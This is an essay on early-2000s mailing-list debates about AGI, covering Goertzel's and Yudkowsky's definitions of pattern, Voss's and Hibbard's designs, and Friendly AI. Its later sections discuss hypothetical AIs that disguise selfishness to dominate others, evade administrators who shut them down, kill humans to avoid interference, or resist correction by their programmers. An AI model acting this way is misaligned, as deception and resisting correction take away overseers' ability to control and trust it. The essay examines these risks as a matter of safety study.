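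Yudkowsky called such methods *generic*, meaning that they apply to any problem but usually solve only a tiny fraction of the cases. He reserved *general* for something that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve once a system has it. He thought AI projects regularly confused the two, solving a few special cases with a generic method and believing they had solved the whole problem.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed less than their vocabulary suggests. Goertzel had written in March that genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutating and recombining them, takes days on moderately complex problems. For a real system with complex goals, he thought "millennia might be an optimistic estimate". Both agreed that nobody could build a mind from evolution alone. They disagreed about whether a method deserves any credit if it would succeed only with unlimited computing. Yudkowsky's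 word is more useful to an engineer, who never has unlimited computing. Goertzel's usage treats intelligence as a matter of degree, which makes it easier to compare very different systems.

Yudkowsky also applied his distinction to neural networks without enough care. The training procedure is generic in his sense, but a trained network is a body of knowledge that may make many new problems easy to solve. The large language models of the 2020s do this over a wide range of tasks, so they have considerable generality by his test, even though a generic method produced them.

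### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Yudkowsky's most vivid example was the 1997 chess match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He wrote that the two were about equally strong, although Kasparov searched 1.8 moves per second and Deep Blue 2 billion. If a pattern's strength depends on simplicity, Deep Blue has the stronger chess pattern, because its method is far simpler than anything in Kasparov's head. But if it depends on how little computation is needed, Kasparov's is enormously stronger, since his knowledge lets him ignore nearly every line of play.

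The figure of 2 billion positions per second for Deep Blue is about ten times too high. Just before the match, its developers put its speed at about 100 million in 1996 and 200 million in 1997, as quoted by Wilken (1997) in *AI*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also gave 200 million, in an article that *Ray Kurzweil is incompetent for computer chess* (Tueschen, 2003) reproduced in order to attack it. The highest figure in these sources is 300 million, from a passage in Partisan Review (2000).

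The correction makes little difference to the contrast. At 200 million positions per second, Deep Blue still examined about 110 million for each of Kasparov's. Over three minutes, a typical time for a move, that is 36 billion positions against 324. Searching ten times faster also gains a chess program little. If it has to consider about six replies at each turn after discarding the hopeless ones, it can look only about 1.3 turns further ahead.

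A more serious problem is that Yudkowsky counted chess positions, while his definition is about computing. A brain does a great deal of computing for each position it considers. It has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons, and if each carried only one signal per second, that would be half a million signals for every position Deep Blue examined. Most of these signals have nothing to do with chess, but nobody could say how many did, so Kasparov's thinking may not have taken less computing than Deep Blue's search. Yudkowsky partly recognised this and doubted that the measure applied to Kasparov. In 1999 he had made the safer claim that Deep Blue won by brute force and that its feat "cannot be compared to cognition".

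He would have done better to compare two machines. In the article that Tueschen attacked, Kurzweil claimed that in 2002 the program Deep Fritz played about as well as Deep Blue while using 1.3 per cent as much computing, because it was better at discarding bad lines. If Kurzweil was right, Deep Fritz had the stronger chess patterns in Yudkowsky's sense, and one could check this by counting.

### Which notion includes the other

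Goertzel replied that his definition allowed for several kinds of simplicity, including a short running time. He regarded Yudkowsky's definition as a special case of his own, in which simplicity was some average of space and time. Yudkowsky answered on 15 April, in *Re: definitions of pattern*, that running time was "Not in the stuff I'm reading" and that Goertzel's definition was a special case of his. Searches for Goertzel's message found only the lines that Yudkowsky quoted in this answer.

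The record supports Goertzel on running time, which his 1992 formula includes. *Structure of Intelligence* (Goertzel, 1993) repeats the formula. Yudkowsky may have read one of the shorter accounts, such as the March 2002 essay, which defines a pattern without mentioning time. Setting a and b to zero in the formula leaves only the amount of computation.

Yudkowsky began his argument for the reverse by defining the distance between two solutions, P and Q, as the computing power a system needs to get from P to Q. If the system guesses at random and each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting on Q, it will need about a million guesses. An improbability can therefore be converted into an amount of computing.

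He did not explain how program length fits in, but the argument can be completed. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible 20-bit programs, so a system that guesses blindly needs about a million attempts to find the right one. For a 40-bit program it needs about a trillion. For such a system, a program's length determines how much computation is needed to find it, so simplicity really is a special case of computational effort. The connection is looser for a system that searches more cleverly. Yudkowsky conceded this when he wrote that a simpler solution is usually, but not always, easier to reach.

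Both men were therefore right within their own frameworks. But Yudkowsky had changed the subject, from how much computation it takes to run a pattern in his 14 April message to how much it takes to find one in his 15 April message. Goertzel's formula counts only the computation needed to run a pattern, and changing its weights cannot make it include the search.

Yudkowsky used a two-step example to show that the effort needed to find a solution matters a great deal. Suppose a system must get from P to Q and then to R, with one chance in a million of guessing each step. If it cannot tell that Q is progress, it has to guess both steps together, so the attempts multiply to a trillion. If it can recognise Q as an improvement, the attempts add up to only two million. He called a problem *manageable* if solving its easy parts makes the hard parts reachable. He wanted an infant AI's environment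 to be manageable too, so that simple skills would help it acquire complex ones.

Yudkowsky admitted that the two notions might be mathematically related, but he still thought it mattered in practice whether a designer looked for simplicity or for "useful complexity", because the knowledge that makes a problem easy may itself be very complicated, as Kasparov's was. That seems right, and it is the best reason to prefer his terms. Goertzel kept looking for a framework broad enough to cover every version. *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (Goertzel, 2020) treated the usual measures of program length as special cases of a wider theory.

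### How each definition suited its author's design

Goertzel's definition suited Novamente, where several methods worked on one shared network. A conclusion drawn by reasoning and a procedure found by evolution could both count as patterns, so he could describe the whole program in the same terms. The definition also led him to expect a lot from widely applicable methods. That June, Goertzel wrote that Novamente would learn abstract ways of thinking through its "generic" procedure-learning mechanisms, given appropriate settings. In April, Yudkowsky had used "generic" for methods that can be applied to everything and solve very little.

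Yudkowsky's definition suited a seed AI, which has to decide whether each change to its own code is worth the computing. He extended it into a scale of difficulty. A programmer can solve a problem directly, make a whole field of problems manageable, make the necessary expertise manageable, or build an AI that does all this. The highest level is an AI that repeatedly improves itself. He thought AI projects failed because they saw only the lowest level, and he compared the result to running into "a thirty-mile wall of rubber cement". The scale is a reasonable warning about the size of the task, but he called its levels "derivatives" without saying what they were derivatives of.

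Yudkowsky's definition also protected his design from criticism. He wrote that many processes often have to work together before they contribute much to general intelligence. If so, a critic who tested one part of DGI and found it useless would not have shown that the whole design failed. Goertzel had the same protection, since he expected intelligence to emerge only from Novamente as a whole.

### Whether anyone could have measured a pattern

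No program can compute c(X) for every X. If a 10,000-bit program could, one could add a short instruction to go through all possible strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The whole program would be little more than 10,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can produce. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist. Goertzel said in both of his 1993 books that c(X) is uncomputable.

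He could still have measured some patterns. If a compression program reduces a file of 1,000 kilobytes to 300, and the software that restores it takes up another 50, the file contains a pattern with an intensity of at least 65 per cent, ignoring running time. However, no test shows that all the patterns have been found. The first ten thousand binary digits of π look random to almost everyone, but a short program produces them. He therefore could not determine St(X), which contains every pattern in X, for any interesting X, or the total amount of pattern in a mind. In March 2002 Goertzel acknowledged that nobody had yet used his formal definitions of intelligence and mind in a calculation or proof.

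The amount of computation is easier to measure. A programmer can run a system on the same tasks with and without a given component and count the operations. This requires a working system and a goal for judging which results are useful. Webmind had had both, though in a slow and unfinished form. Yudkowsky's measure would have worked better on Goertzel's programs, since Yudkowsky had none of his own. It would still have covered only the tasks that someone chose to try, and neither man had a list of problems broad enough to show that a component was "general".

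### Rogers and the theory of unlimited computing

The practical value of such theory came up again on the AGI list in early November 2002. Goertzel had claimed that the general problem of intelligence cannot be solved without infinite computing resources, and James Rogers asked what infinite resources had to do with it. In reply, Goertzel cited the work of Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who had described an ideal intelligent program called AIXI.

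Hutter's approach applies to any definition that treats intelligence as getting the highest score on some measure while acting in an environment. AIXI needs infinite computing power. A limited version, AIXItl, searches all programs up to a certain length and running time, works out which would do best, and runs that one. Hutter proved that it does about as well as any other program within those limits, apart from constant factors.

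Those constants hide the amount of computation needed to try every program. A program of 100 bits is barely long enough to hold a dozen letters, but there are about 10³⁰ such programs, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. Goertzel told Rogers that AIXItl was therefore not a good way to build an AGI. He still valued Hutter's work because he thought it showed that, if one accepts that kind of definition, building an AGI is basically a matter of using space and time efficiently. He had drawn the same conclusion in March from earlier work by Ray Solomonoff. This is very close to Yudkowsky's view in April, because if efficiency is the whole problem, a definition of pattern that ignores the space and time a computation needs leaves out the main difficulty.

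Rogers thought a well-designed system could adapt to whatever problems it often encountered, as people do. Goertzel agreed, but replied that any finite program can solve only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible problems. Rogers admired the work of Hutter and his colleague Jürgen Schmidhuber, but believed it rested on unstated assumptions that were misleading in practice. He said he was not at liberty to explain which ones, and Goertzel replied that this left them with little to discuss.

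## Peter Voss, Bill Hibbard and James Rogers on whether intelligence is learned

Rogers and Goertzel agreed that an AGI would have to adapt to the problems it met, but they did not settle how much its builders must put in at the start. Voss proposed building in a handful of general abilities and almost no knowledge. In the summary of his chapter for the planned book, *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) defined general intelligence as the subject-independent skills a system needs to acquire knowledge of many subjects. He called this "the ability to learn anything".

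The summary appeared in August 2002, but the book that Goertzel and Pennachin edited came out only in 2007. Some of Voss's chapter clearly dates from 2002. He still writes of "Real AI", and his test machine is an ordinary PC of about that year, with a 2-gigahertz processor and 512 megabytes of memory. In an interview with Intel, he also dated the writing of the book to 2002. However, a note in the chapter describes Shane Legg, who co-wrote one section, as "then" at Voss's company, so somebody edited the text after Legg had left. A feature in the 2007 text may therefore not have worked in 2002.

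### A few general abilities

In the published chapter, Voss listed five basic abilities the system needed: recognising patterns, relating them to each other, learning actions, using feedback about its goals, and adjusting its own settings. He believed abstract thought, language and logic would all develop from these without any other basic function, and he admitted that this was controversial.

The program represented whatever it perceived as a list of numbers, one for each feature. Voss kept the exact rules proprietary, but as an illustration, suppose the program measures size and brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and has stored a ball as (0.30, 0.80), with a tolerance of 0.05 on each number. A new ball at (0.32, 0.84) falls within the tolerance, so the program treats it as the same kind of thing and shifts the stored pattern slightly towards it, which Voss called "nudging". If it shifts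 a tenth of the way, the pattern becomes (0.302, 0.804). A ball at (0.60, 0.80) is too different and gets its own entry.

The program therefore stored more patterns where the environment was varied, and deleted those that turned out not to matter. Voss took this idea partly from "growing neural gas", a method in which a network adds nodes as its data require. The program linked patterns that occurred together or one after another. Recognising one pattern made it readier to recognise the patterns linked to it, which helped with ambiguous cases.

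The program learned actions from a teacher or by random exploration, and feedback strengthened or weakened the link between a situation and an action. Its actions could move objects in its environment or change what it was attending to. It could also monitor and change its own settings, such as how much to explore or how much noise to tolerate. Voss regarded curiosity and boredom as states of this control system.

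His target was the learning ability of a higher primate or a young child. He considered work on robotics, language or formal logic a "costly sideshow" at that stage, because humans differ little genetically from other higher animals and evolution produced the difference quickly. These reasons support his view less than they seem to, because evolution started from a complete ape, whose brain may have had many features that language later depended on. An engineer who matches an ape's performance by different means may lack those features and find that language doesn't follow.

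Voss also gave his program only crude senses, arguing that Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking showed how little high intelligence depends on sight, hearing or movement. But Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old, Hawking became ill as an adult, and both had human brains. Their examples show that a mind can manage with reduced senses, but not that one can be built with them.

### What Adaptive A.I. had running

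At the end of 2001, Voss described his company, Adaptive A.I., as still in incubation. In a recruiting message of 13 December 2002, he wrote that the work had reached the point where he needed people to design, run and analyse training and testing tasks.

The published chapter fits this date. Voss listed five stages of development, from a software framework to "integrated low-level cognition" and then greater functionality, and said the company was working on the fifth. The program was written in C# for Microsoft's .NET, first fully released in February 2002, so the program was probably still quite new when he advertised. It ran on a single PC and could process several complex patterns a second against hundreds of thousands of stored features.

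Most of the testing took place in simulated two-dimensional worlds, and Voss described three sample tasks:

- As a security monitor, the system would learn the normal appearance of a building by watching it, and minor disturbances from examples. It had to report anything else as a major alarm, and to look more closely whenever something was abnormal.
- As a sight assistant, it would move a simulated eye on spoken command and name at least a hundred objects that a trainer had taught it.
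- As a maze explorer, it would find out which objects helped or hindered it, avoid the harmful ones and learn tricks, much as a dog does.

Voss readily admitted that other programs had done all this many times. He thought the achievement was that one system did it without task-specific programming. That is the right thing to test, but he published no scores. A convincing trial would have kept the code unchanged, let an outsider choose a new environment, and reported the failures and the number of settings changed. The three tasks are also rather alike. Each mainly requires the system to recognise things in a flat scene and respond to them, so success on all three would have been far from a general ability to learn.

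### Voss's case against other designs

Voss objected most strongly to typing knowledge into a system. His main example was Cyc, whose staff had spent years entering common-sense facts in logical form. He doubted that any number of facts would be enough, because Cyc could not acquire knowledge by itself. It also defined words such as "dog" only through other words, which is the *symbol grounding problem* that Harnad had illustrated with the Chinese dictionary. Voss thought such systems were brittle as well, meaning that they fail in situations their programmers did not anticipate.

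In the section they wrote together, Voss and Legg extended the objection to Novamente. They thought its aim was probably the closest to their own, and granted that its nodes and links were easier to understand than a pure neural network. But they argued that its high-level reasoning contained meanings its designers had put there, which had no basis in the system's own experience.

Goertzel and Pennachin answered this argument well in their editors' introduction to the book. They pointed out that a rule of uncertain logic takes in numbers attached to some nodes and links and produces numbers for others, which is not very different from what a neural network does. They thought it mattered more whether a system gets its knowledge from experience or from human experts, and both Novamente and NARS were meant to form their own statements from experience. The grounding argument is therefore much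 stronger against typing in facts than against logic. Novamente's designers fixed its rules of inference in advance, but Voss also fixed the rules his program used to compare patterns.

He was equally opposed to letting evolution design the system. Evolution needs huge numbers of trials, its products are hard to understand, and nobody knew of a single measure of general intelligence for selecting them. He also saw no reason to copy the brain, since engineers had built aeroplanes without copying birds. Voss wanted people to design the learning machinery explicitly and the system to learn nearly everything it knew.

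Voss rejected *back-propagation*, a training method that later became very important. It calculates how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error and adjusts them all slightly. He called it one of the most powerful training methods but thought it poorly suited to learning one thing at a time. He also thought that networks with a fixed layout adapted badly.

Voss explained the neglect of AGI with what he called a caricature. In it, 80 per cent of AI researchers reject the idea of general intelligence, and 80 per cent of the rest think a human-level machine is impossible or very distant. Of those who remain, 80 per cent work on narrow projects, and 80 per cent of the rest have a poor conceptual framework. That leaves 16 researchers in every 10,000 (0.2⁴). The percentages are invented, and the fourth assumes that Voss's own framework was right.

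### What Goertzel, Wang and Yudkowsky thought

The survey of AGI projects in the 2007 introduction is more detailed than Goertzel's brief remarks about Voss in February 2002. At least part of it was written after the original disputes, because it covers Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which dates from 2003. Goertzel and Pennachin placed Voss among the builders of neural networks. They traced his ideas to neural gas, cognitive psychology and "objectivist epistemology", the novelist Ayn Rand's theory of knowledge. They described his programs as a series of increasingly complex "virtual primates", but warned readers not to take this literally, because the first one perceived and acted on the Windows desktop. They also compared him with Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots at MIT, but noted that Voss saw no need for a physical body.

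The editors, Goertzel and Pennachin, were friendly towards Voss, but elsewhere in their introduction they made a point that counts against him. Goertzel had already told Noziglia that much of human intelligence is specialised, and he and Pennachin added that people are slow and clumsy at tasks for which they have no special circuits. For example, people estimate probabilities much better when the problem involves a familiar social situation. Goertzel and Pennachin guessed that any AGI with similarly limited resources would need specialised abilities too. They did not apply this to Voss, but if they were right, his five abilities would have been too few or too slow.

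Searches found no direct comment by Wang or Yudkowsky on Voss's design from this period. Like Voss, Wang thought a system should get its knowledge from experience, but he used a logic to process it, whereas Voss expected a system to learn logic much later. Yudkowsky's theory differed more from Voss's. In the abstract of his chapter, Yudkowsky described general intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of specialised processes that depend on one another. On that view, Voss's program would have improved for a while and then stalled at the first task that needed a process it lacked.

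### The exchange over Hibbard's book

Bill Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, published the book *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002. On 22 October Goertzel posted a four-point summary of it to SL4. The first point was that programmers cannot program intelligent behaviour, and that machines will have to learn it by imitating the reinforcement learning of human brains. In *reinforcement learning*, a system receives a reward or a penalty for what it does and comes to favour whatever brought rewards.

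Rogers (2002), in *Re: New Singularity-relevant book*, called this nonsensical. He thought it confused intelligence with knowledge, because a machine must already be intelligent to learn, so somebody must build the first intelligent mechanism or it must arise by accident. He added that people clearly can program intelligent behaviour, although they do it badly when the task is very complex. He also saw nothing special about human brains, since he thought any system that learns has the properties Hibbard described.

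Replying about four hours later, Hibbard (2002) agreed that it would be nonsense to say a machine learns its intelligence, but said his claim was that it learns intelligent *behaviours*. The wording of the summary supports him, so Rogers had attacked a claim Hibbard did not make. Rogers's second objection was about behaviour, and Hibbard partly conceded it. He wrote that perhaps he should not have said "cannot", but that in practice the claim was true.

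Whether intelligent behaviour has to be learned depends on what counts as intelligent. Deep Blue's programmers gave it most of what it needed to beat Kasparov at chess, but nobody could write out in advance what a person should do in every conversation or unfamiliar kitchen. Rogers was right about single tasks, but an AGI would need a wide range of behaviour, and Hibbard was right that this would have to be learned.

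Hibbard retreated further, saying he had mentioned the brain's reinforcement learning only to make the point that intelligent machines would be more like brains than like current machines. That is too vague to guide a designer. But Rogers was also wrong that all learning systems are alike in this respect. A program that learns to recognise letters from labelled examples is given the correct answer each time, while one that learns from rewards is told only how well it did, often long afterwards.

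This delay creates the *temporal credit assignment problem*. If a player wins a chess game after 40 moves, which moves deserve the credit? Hibbard believed that consciousness evolved to solve this problem by letting animals simulate events that are not happening. He claimed that any known effective solution requires a simulation of the world. Computer scientists already had one that did not. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it updates the estimate:

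Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, α sets the speed of learning, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If a reward of 1 comes after three moves and γ is 0.9, the last move eventually gets a value of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the first 0.81. The earlier moves gain their values over repeated attempts, and the program never has to simulate anything. Hibbard had a point about efficiency, because a system that can try actions in a simulation needs far fewer attempts in the real world.

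Rogers and Hibbard agreed more about goals. Rogers thought emotions give a newborn animal its first goals, without which it would have no reason to explore and learn. Hibbard, following the scientists Francis Crick and Gerald Edelman, thought emotions determine which behaviours a brain reinforces. Both thought human happiness was a better source of rewards for a machine than a copy of human emotions. Hibbard included this proposal in a 2003 critique of Yudkowsky. A system that learns from rewards cannot start by learning what counts as a reward, so its designers have to supply that too.

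Hibbard and Rogers also disagreed about how much a machine could learn about people. Hibbard predicted that superintelligent machines would know billions of people well, compared with about 200 for a human, and would be more conscious as a result. Rogers expected a machine with limited memory to store most people as slight variations on a typical human. He also observed that city dwellers do not seem more conscious than country people. Hibbard answered that he meant knowing people well, not just meeting them, and that a larger machine brain would not need to average them out.

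### Three separate questions

Hibbard was mainly talking about where a machine's knowledge and skills come from, while Rogers wanted to know where its ability to learn comes from. Voss and Yudkowsky disagreed on a third question, how much structure that ability requires. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Voss, for example, wanted the system to acquire its own knowledge through a simple learning method designed by engineers.

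| | Voss | Hibbard | Rogers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the knowledge come from? | The system's own experience, and teaching | Learning, for all practical purposes | Learning or programming, depending on the task |
| Where does the learning method come from? | Engineers, though the system may later improve it | Not from learning; he did not say where | Design or accident, before any learning begins |
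| How much built-in structure does it need? | Five general abilities | Rewards and a way to simulate the world | An intelligent mechanism and some initial goals |

The large neural networks of the 2020s have largely settled the first question in favour of learning. But they acquired most of their knowledge from text, not through their own senses and actions as Voss intended.

Reinforcement learning came later, and its role was smaller than Hibbard expected. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on R1-Zero, a model it trained by rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers could be checked, without showing it worked solutions at that stage. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics examination rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Before this training, the underlying network had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That April, researchers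 led by Yang Yue at Tsinghua University found that networks of this kind could often solve the same problems before the reward training if they were allowed enough attempts. In those experiments, rewards mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already sometimes do. This fits Rogers's claim that a learner must have something to start with, although this model had learned most of what it started with.

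Rogers's main argument, that some learning method has to be there first, was about the second question, and it still holds. People chose the layout of these networks and the rule for adjusting them, which is usually back-propagation, the method that Voss had passed over. But a system can learn better ways to learn, and the first method can be much cruder than the ones it leads to, as it was in evolution. GPT-3, for instance, picked up new tasks from a few examples using a procedure that no programmer wrote, and its connections did not change as it did so. In October 2025 a team at Google DeepMind published a reinforcement learning rule that a computer had discovered by trying out rules on many simulated agents. On a standard set of Atari video games, it did better than the rules people had designed, though people had still designed the process that searched for it.

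The third question is harder. The initial mechanism can be short. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a language model, including the code to train it, in about 200 lines of Python. His program only learns to invent plausible names. Large models use the same basic method, though they need far more code to run efficiently on thousands of processors. Measured in lines of code, Karpathy's program is much closer to Voss's few abilities than to Yudkowsky's many specialised processes.

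Yudkowsky was partly right, however, because specialised processes develop during training. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its language models adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the approximate size of the answer, another determines that the last digit is 5, and the model combines the results to get 95. Nobody designed these processes. A mind may well need a lot of specialised machinery, as Yudkowsky and the editors of the 2007 book believed, but its builders do not have to supply all of it.

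They have to supply a great deal of data and computing instead. DeepSeek's network has 671 billion adjustable numbers, while Voss's prototype held a few hundred thousand features. A child hears about 100 million words by the age of 12, and DeepSeek's network processed about 150,000 times as many tokens. Children have other experience to learn from, but evolution may also have given them useful structure. If so, the amount of structure a learner needs depends partly on how much data it can get.

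Voss's complaint about back-propagation has also held up better than his decision to do without it. Developers usually stop changing a large model's connections once they release it, and further training on new material can damage what it learned before. In November 2025 researchers at Google were still proposing designs to overcome this problem. Voss had specified a system that would keep learning from single examples without losing what it had already learned. He was right that this ability would be valuable, but machines without it have got further than he thought they could.

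## Whether safety design had to come first, 2000 to 2001

A machine's designers have to supply its first goals, and from 2000 people on the SL4 list argued about how early in a project they must make those goals safe. One member asked Goertzel whether he worried about runaway AI, or about people putting an AI they could control to evil or short-sighted uses. Goertzel answered on 1 October 2000 that he had no "big" concerns about an AI turning evil from its own motives, but that he did worry about evil people using AI.

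He reasoned that AI systems on the Internet would grow up serving people rather than among predators and prey, and that the most useful ones would do best, so nothing would give them an urge for aggression. He did not know what would happen once they were no longer mainly servants, but he attached some speculation from his forthcoming book, *Creating Internet Intelligence*.

The book excerpt is less reassuring than the message. In it Goertzel imagined a society of Webminds whose programmers had made them compassionate, so that each became happier when the others were happy. He thought, based on simulations, that this would make the whole community more intelligent. But a single selfish Webmind could "make itself king", others would copy it, and the compassionate society would dissolve. Because nobody owns the Net, he saw no way for a central authority to keep selfish Webminds off it. The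 compassionate Webminds would have to shun the selfish ones, but the selfish ones would learn to disguise themselves, and some innocent Webminds would be shunned by mistake. He doubted this would end in war, because Webminds could change themselves quickly and might be able to rewrite their own code in a decade or so.

Goertzel had said in the message that an AI's success would not depend on becoming "leader of the pack". In the excerpt, however, selfishness benefits an AI by helping it become the leader, and his remedy depends on Webminds detecting that selfishness.

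### Which projects were dangerous

On 2 October Brian Atkins, the director of the Singularity Institute, forwarded Goertzel's message to the Extropians list, where he was arguing with Eugene Leitl, who was mainly interested in molecular circuitry. Leitl wanted researchers to give up dangerous technologies, including AI, for a time. Atkins had told him that the world had no "Turing Police" to enforce this, and Leitl had replied, "Perhaps there should be one." Leitl said the debate had driven him to a position he would never have dreamed of holding, although he expected no real threat for two or three decades.

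Brian Atkins answered that Leitl's own field might lead to dangerous AI. He said Hugo de Garis, who was trying to evolve an artificial brain, was just waiting for faster hardware, which molecular circuitry could provide. Atkins wrote that the Institute should be the least of Leitl's worries because it had no plans "at this point" to use evolutionary programming.

Leitl replied on 4 October that he did not consider the Institute "a considerable threat". It had few resources, worked on what he called brittle AI, and had ruled out evolutionary methods. He was more afraid of de Garis, military research, and people who might release self-evolving worms onto the Internet. He defended his own work by arguing that people would need such hardware to copy their minds into computers, which he saw as humanity's only long-term hope.

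Leitl thought the Institute was harmless largely because he expected it to fail, which would be no comfort if Yudkowsky turned out to be right about seed AI. Brian Atkins's defence was incomplete. Avoiding evolution would remove one way of losing control of a program's goals, but the Institute still intended to build a seed AI. Leitl warned that evolution might come in "via the back door" once code was rewriting code, and he asked whether the Institute would keep its program offline.

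Leitl was much harsher about Goertzel's message. He thought people misusing AI was the lesser danger, since "You can't use a god." He argued that administrators would hunt AIs loose on the Internet and shut down their machines, so the survivors would be stealthy and cunning. He asked what models Goertzel's simulations were based on and demanded "cold, hard numbers" in place of intuition. The request was fair, but Leitl had no numbers either. His scenario also applies better to worms than to Webmind, because as long as Webmind ran on its owners' computers, they could choose which versions to keep.

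### How fast an AI would improve

On 24 October, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he and Goertzel had exchanged comments on Friendly AI, but had put off a fuller discussion until Yudkowsky could read the new documents on Webmind's design and Goertzel could read the unpublished section on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky understood Goertzel to imagine a Friendly AI that would rise slowly beyond human intelligence while still working within a human economy. He hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely or, failing that, that it made sense to "overdesign" for one.

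The description is Yudkowsky's, but it fits Goertzel's book excerpt, in which Webminds pay each other for answers, serve commercial goals and raise their young. All of these activities take time.

A calculation that is not from the exchange shows how much the forecast depends on its assumptions. Suppose an AI needs 12 months for its first round of self-improvement and half as long for each round after that. Twenty rounds take just under 24 months, and the last 16 take only about six weeks. If every round also requires at least a month of trials in the outside world, those 16 rounds take at least 16 months. If each round takes longer than the one before, the rise never becomes fast. Neither man could measure how quickly the rounds would shorten or how much outside help they would require.

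Yudkowsky expected the rounds of self-improvement to get shorter because transistors are much faster than neurons, and because an AI could add hardware and use each improvement to find the next. He also thought the AI would soon need little from the human economy. He believed that once it worked out how proteins fold, it could get nanotechnology just by ordering custom DNA from commercial laboratories and having them turn it into proteins. He was too confident about this step. Since 2020, programs such as DeepMind's AlphaFold have predicted the structures of a vast number of proteins, but the nanotechnology he had in mind has not followed.

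### Preparing for a case that may not arise

Goertzel could accept the argument for overdesign without changing his forecast. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained the argument by comparing two people planning a toll bridge. The cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while the cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. He argued that someone designing a safe AI should be cautious like the engineer and assume that the AI's rise will take weeks or hours, that nobody can shut it down, and that the first version has to be right.

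Yudkowsky also argued that planners should consider what is at stake as well as what is likely. A few million lives would depend on an AI that controls traffic, and billions would depend on a superintelligent one. Since 0.1 per cent of six billion people is six million, a 0.1 per cent chance of a superintelligent AI would deserve as much weight as the certainty of a traffic AI. He did not take this arithmetic literally, but he thought it supported his point.

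As a decision under uncertainty, the argument is that a project should prepare for the fast case if

p × d × L > C

where p is the chance of a fast rise, d is the amount by which preparation lowers the chance of disaster if one happens, L is the loss in a disaster, and C is the cost of preparing. Even with p at 1 per cent and d at 10 per cent, preparation would save six million lives on average. No software budget looks large beside that.

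Yudkowsky predicted that a project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. In a team of 45, like Webmind's, that would be the work of at most about four people.

Yudkowsky's own experience hardly supported that figure. In September 2000 he had interrupted *Coding a Transhuman AI* to write what he called a small subpaper on Friendly AI. *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which released a draft on 18 April, put the time at eight months and the length at 740 kilobytes, compared with 360 for the rest of the essay. This was writing rather than programming, but it was the only part of the work he had tried, and he had badly underestimated it. He also limited the prediction to projects whose programmers design the AI deliberately. He thought Friendliness would be harder to achieve with evolution, and substantially harder in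 a population of AIs that socialised and evolved, which is very close to what Goertzel had described in his book.

A larger difficulty is estimating d. Nobody knew whether safety features designed in 2001 would suit whatever program eventually took off, and if they did not, d might be close to zero. Goertzel could therefore prefer to wait until he had a working infant AI to study. The formula leaves out this option of preparing later instead of now. Waiting is dangerous only if a program might take off before the later work is finished, or if that work would take far more resources than preparing now.

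Yudkowsky answered each point. He argued that when a rise becomes possible depends on the AI's computing power and its skill at rewriting itself, not on how much safety work its makers have done. Faster computers, he added, would make it easier to build an AI but no easier to build a Friendly one. He also argued that a designer can split a unified goal system into separate drives later on, but would find it much harder to unify separate drives. The last argument is good engineering advice at any speed of takeoff, but the first was weak when applied to a program as slow as Webmind.

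If a small chance of catastrophe outweighs ordinary drawbacks, the argument from stakes may also be a reason not to build the AI at all. Leitl had reached that conclusion. Yudkowsky replied in the book that humanity was not united enough to give up AI. If the liberal democracies stopped, he argued, computers would keep improving until a less scrupulous state, a faction or a lone programmer could build an AI. He also believed that a Friendly AI would help people survive nanotechnology. His case for going ahead depends on these claims about politics and other technologies as much as on the design.

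The slow case also has its own dangers, separate from those of the fast one. Goertzel feared that people would use AI for evil ends, and they could do so with programs that never became superintelligent. Yudkowsky imagined a Friendly AI refusing a bad request and telling the customer to buy a "tool-level AI" instead, which the customer could then do.

### Friendliness as the only supergoal

In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the only supergoal, and everything else, including the AI's own improvement, is a subgoal. He took Friendliness to mean mainly respecting what people want: the AI should not cause involuntary pain or death, and should try to fulfil requests.

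The computer scientist Marvin Minsky heard Yudkowsky speak on Friendly AI in the autumn of 2000 and suggested that an AI asked to prove Goldbach's conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to prevent any interference. Yudkowsky's design was meant to prevent such outcomes. The AI would pursue the proof only because people wanted it, so killing them would defeat its purpose.

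Yudkowsky complained that Minsky had not got very far and dismissed him. That was hasty, because the design handles the example only if the AI already understands what people want. Yudkowsky discussed a very similar case in the book, and granted that everyone in the audience uses complicated knowledge of their own to recognise the plan as unfriendly. He wrote that if somebody could build an AI that fully understood that knowledge, there might be no need for compromise.

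### Programmers as fallible witnesses

The programmers might also describe Friendliness wrongly. An AI that took their description as final would have a reason to resist correction, since a corrected version would do less of what the description requires. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to treat its description of Friendliness as an estimate of something outside itself, and the programmers' statements as evidence about that thing. He called this *external reference semantics*.

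Suppose the AI considers an action equally likely to be Friendly or unfriendly. If a programmer who is right 95 per cent of the time types that the action is unfriendly, the probability that it is unfriendly rises from 50 to 95 per cent. If a second, independent programmer of the same reliability agrees, it rises to about 99.7 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why such an AI would welcome a correction, because it learns more about what it was already trying to do.

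In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects it, and the AI learns to distinguish what she meant from what she typed. Later it should learn that she can also be wrong about facts, and later still that her moral reasoning can be wrong.

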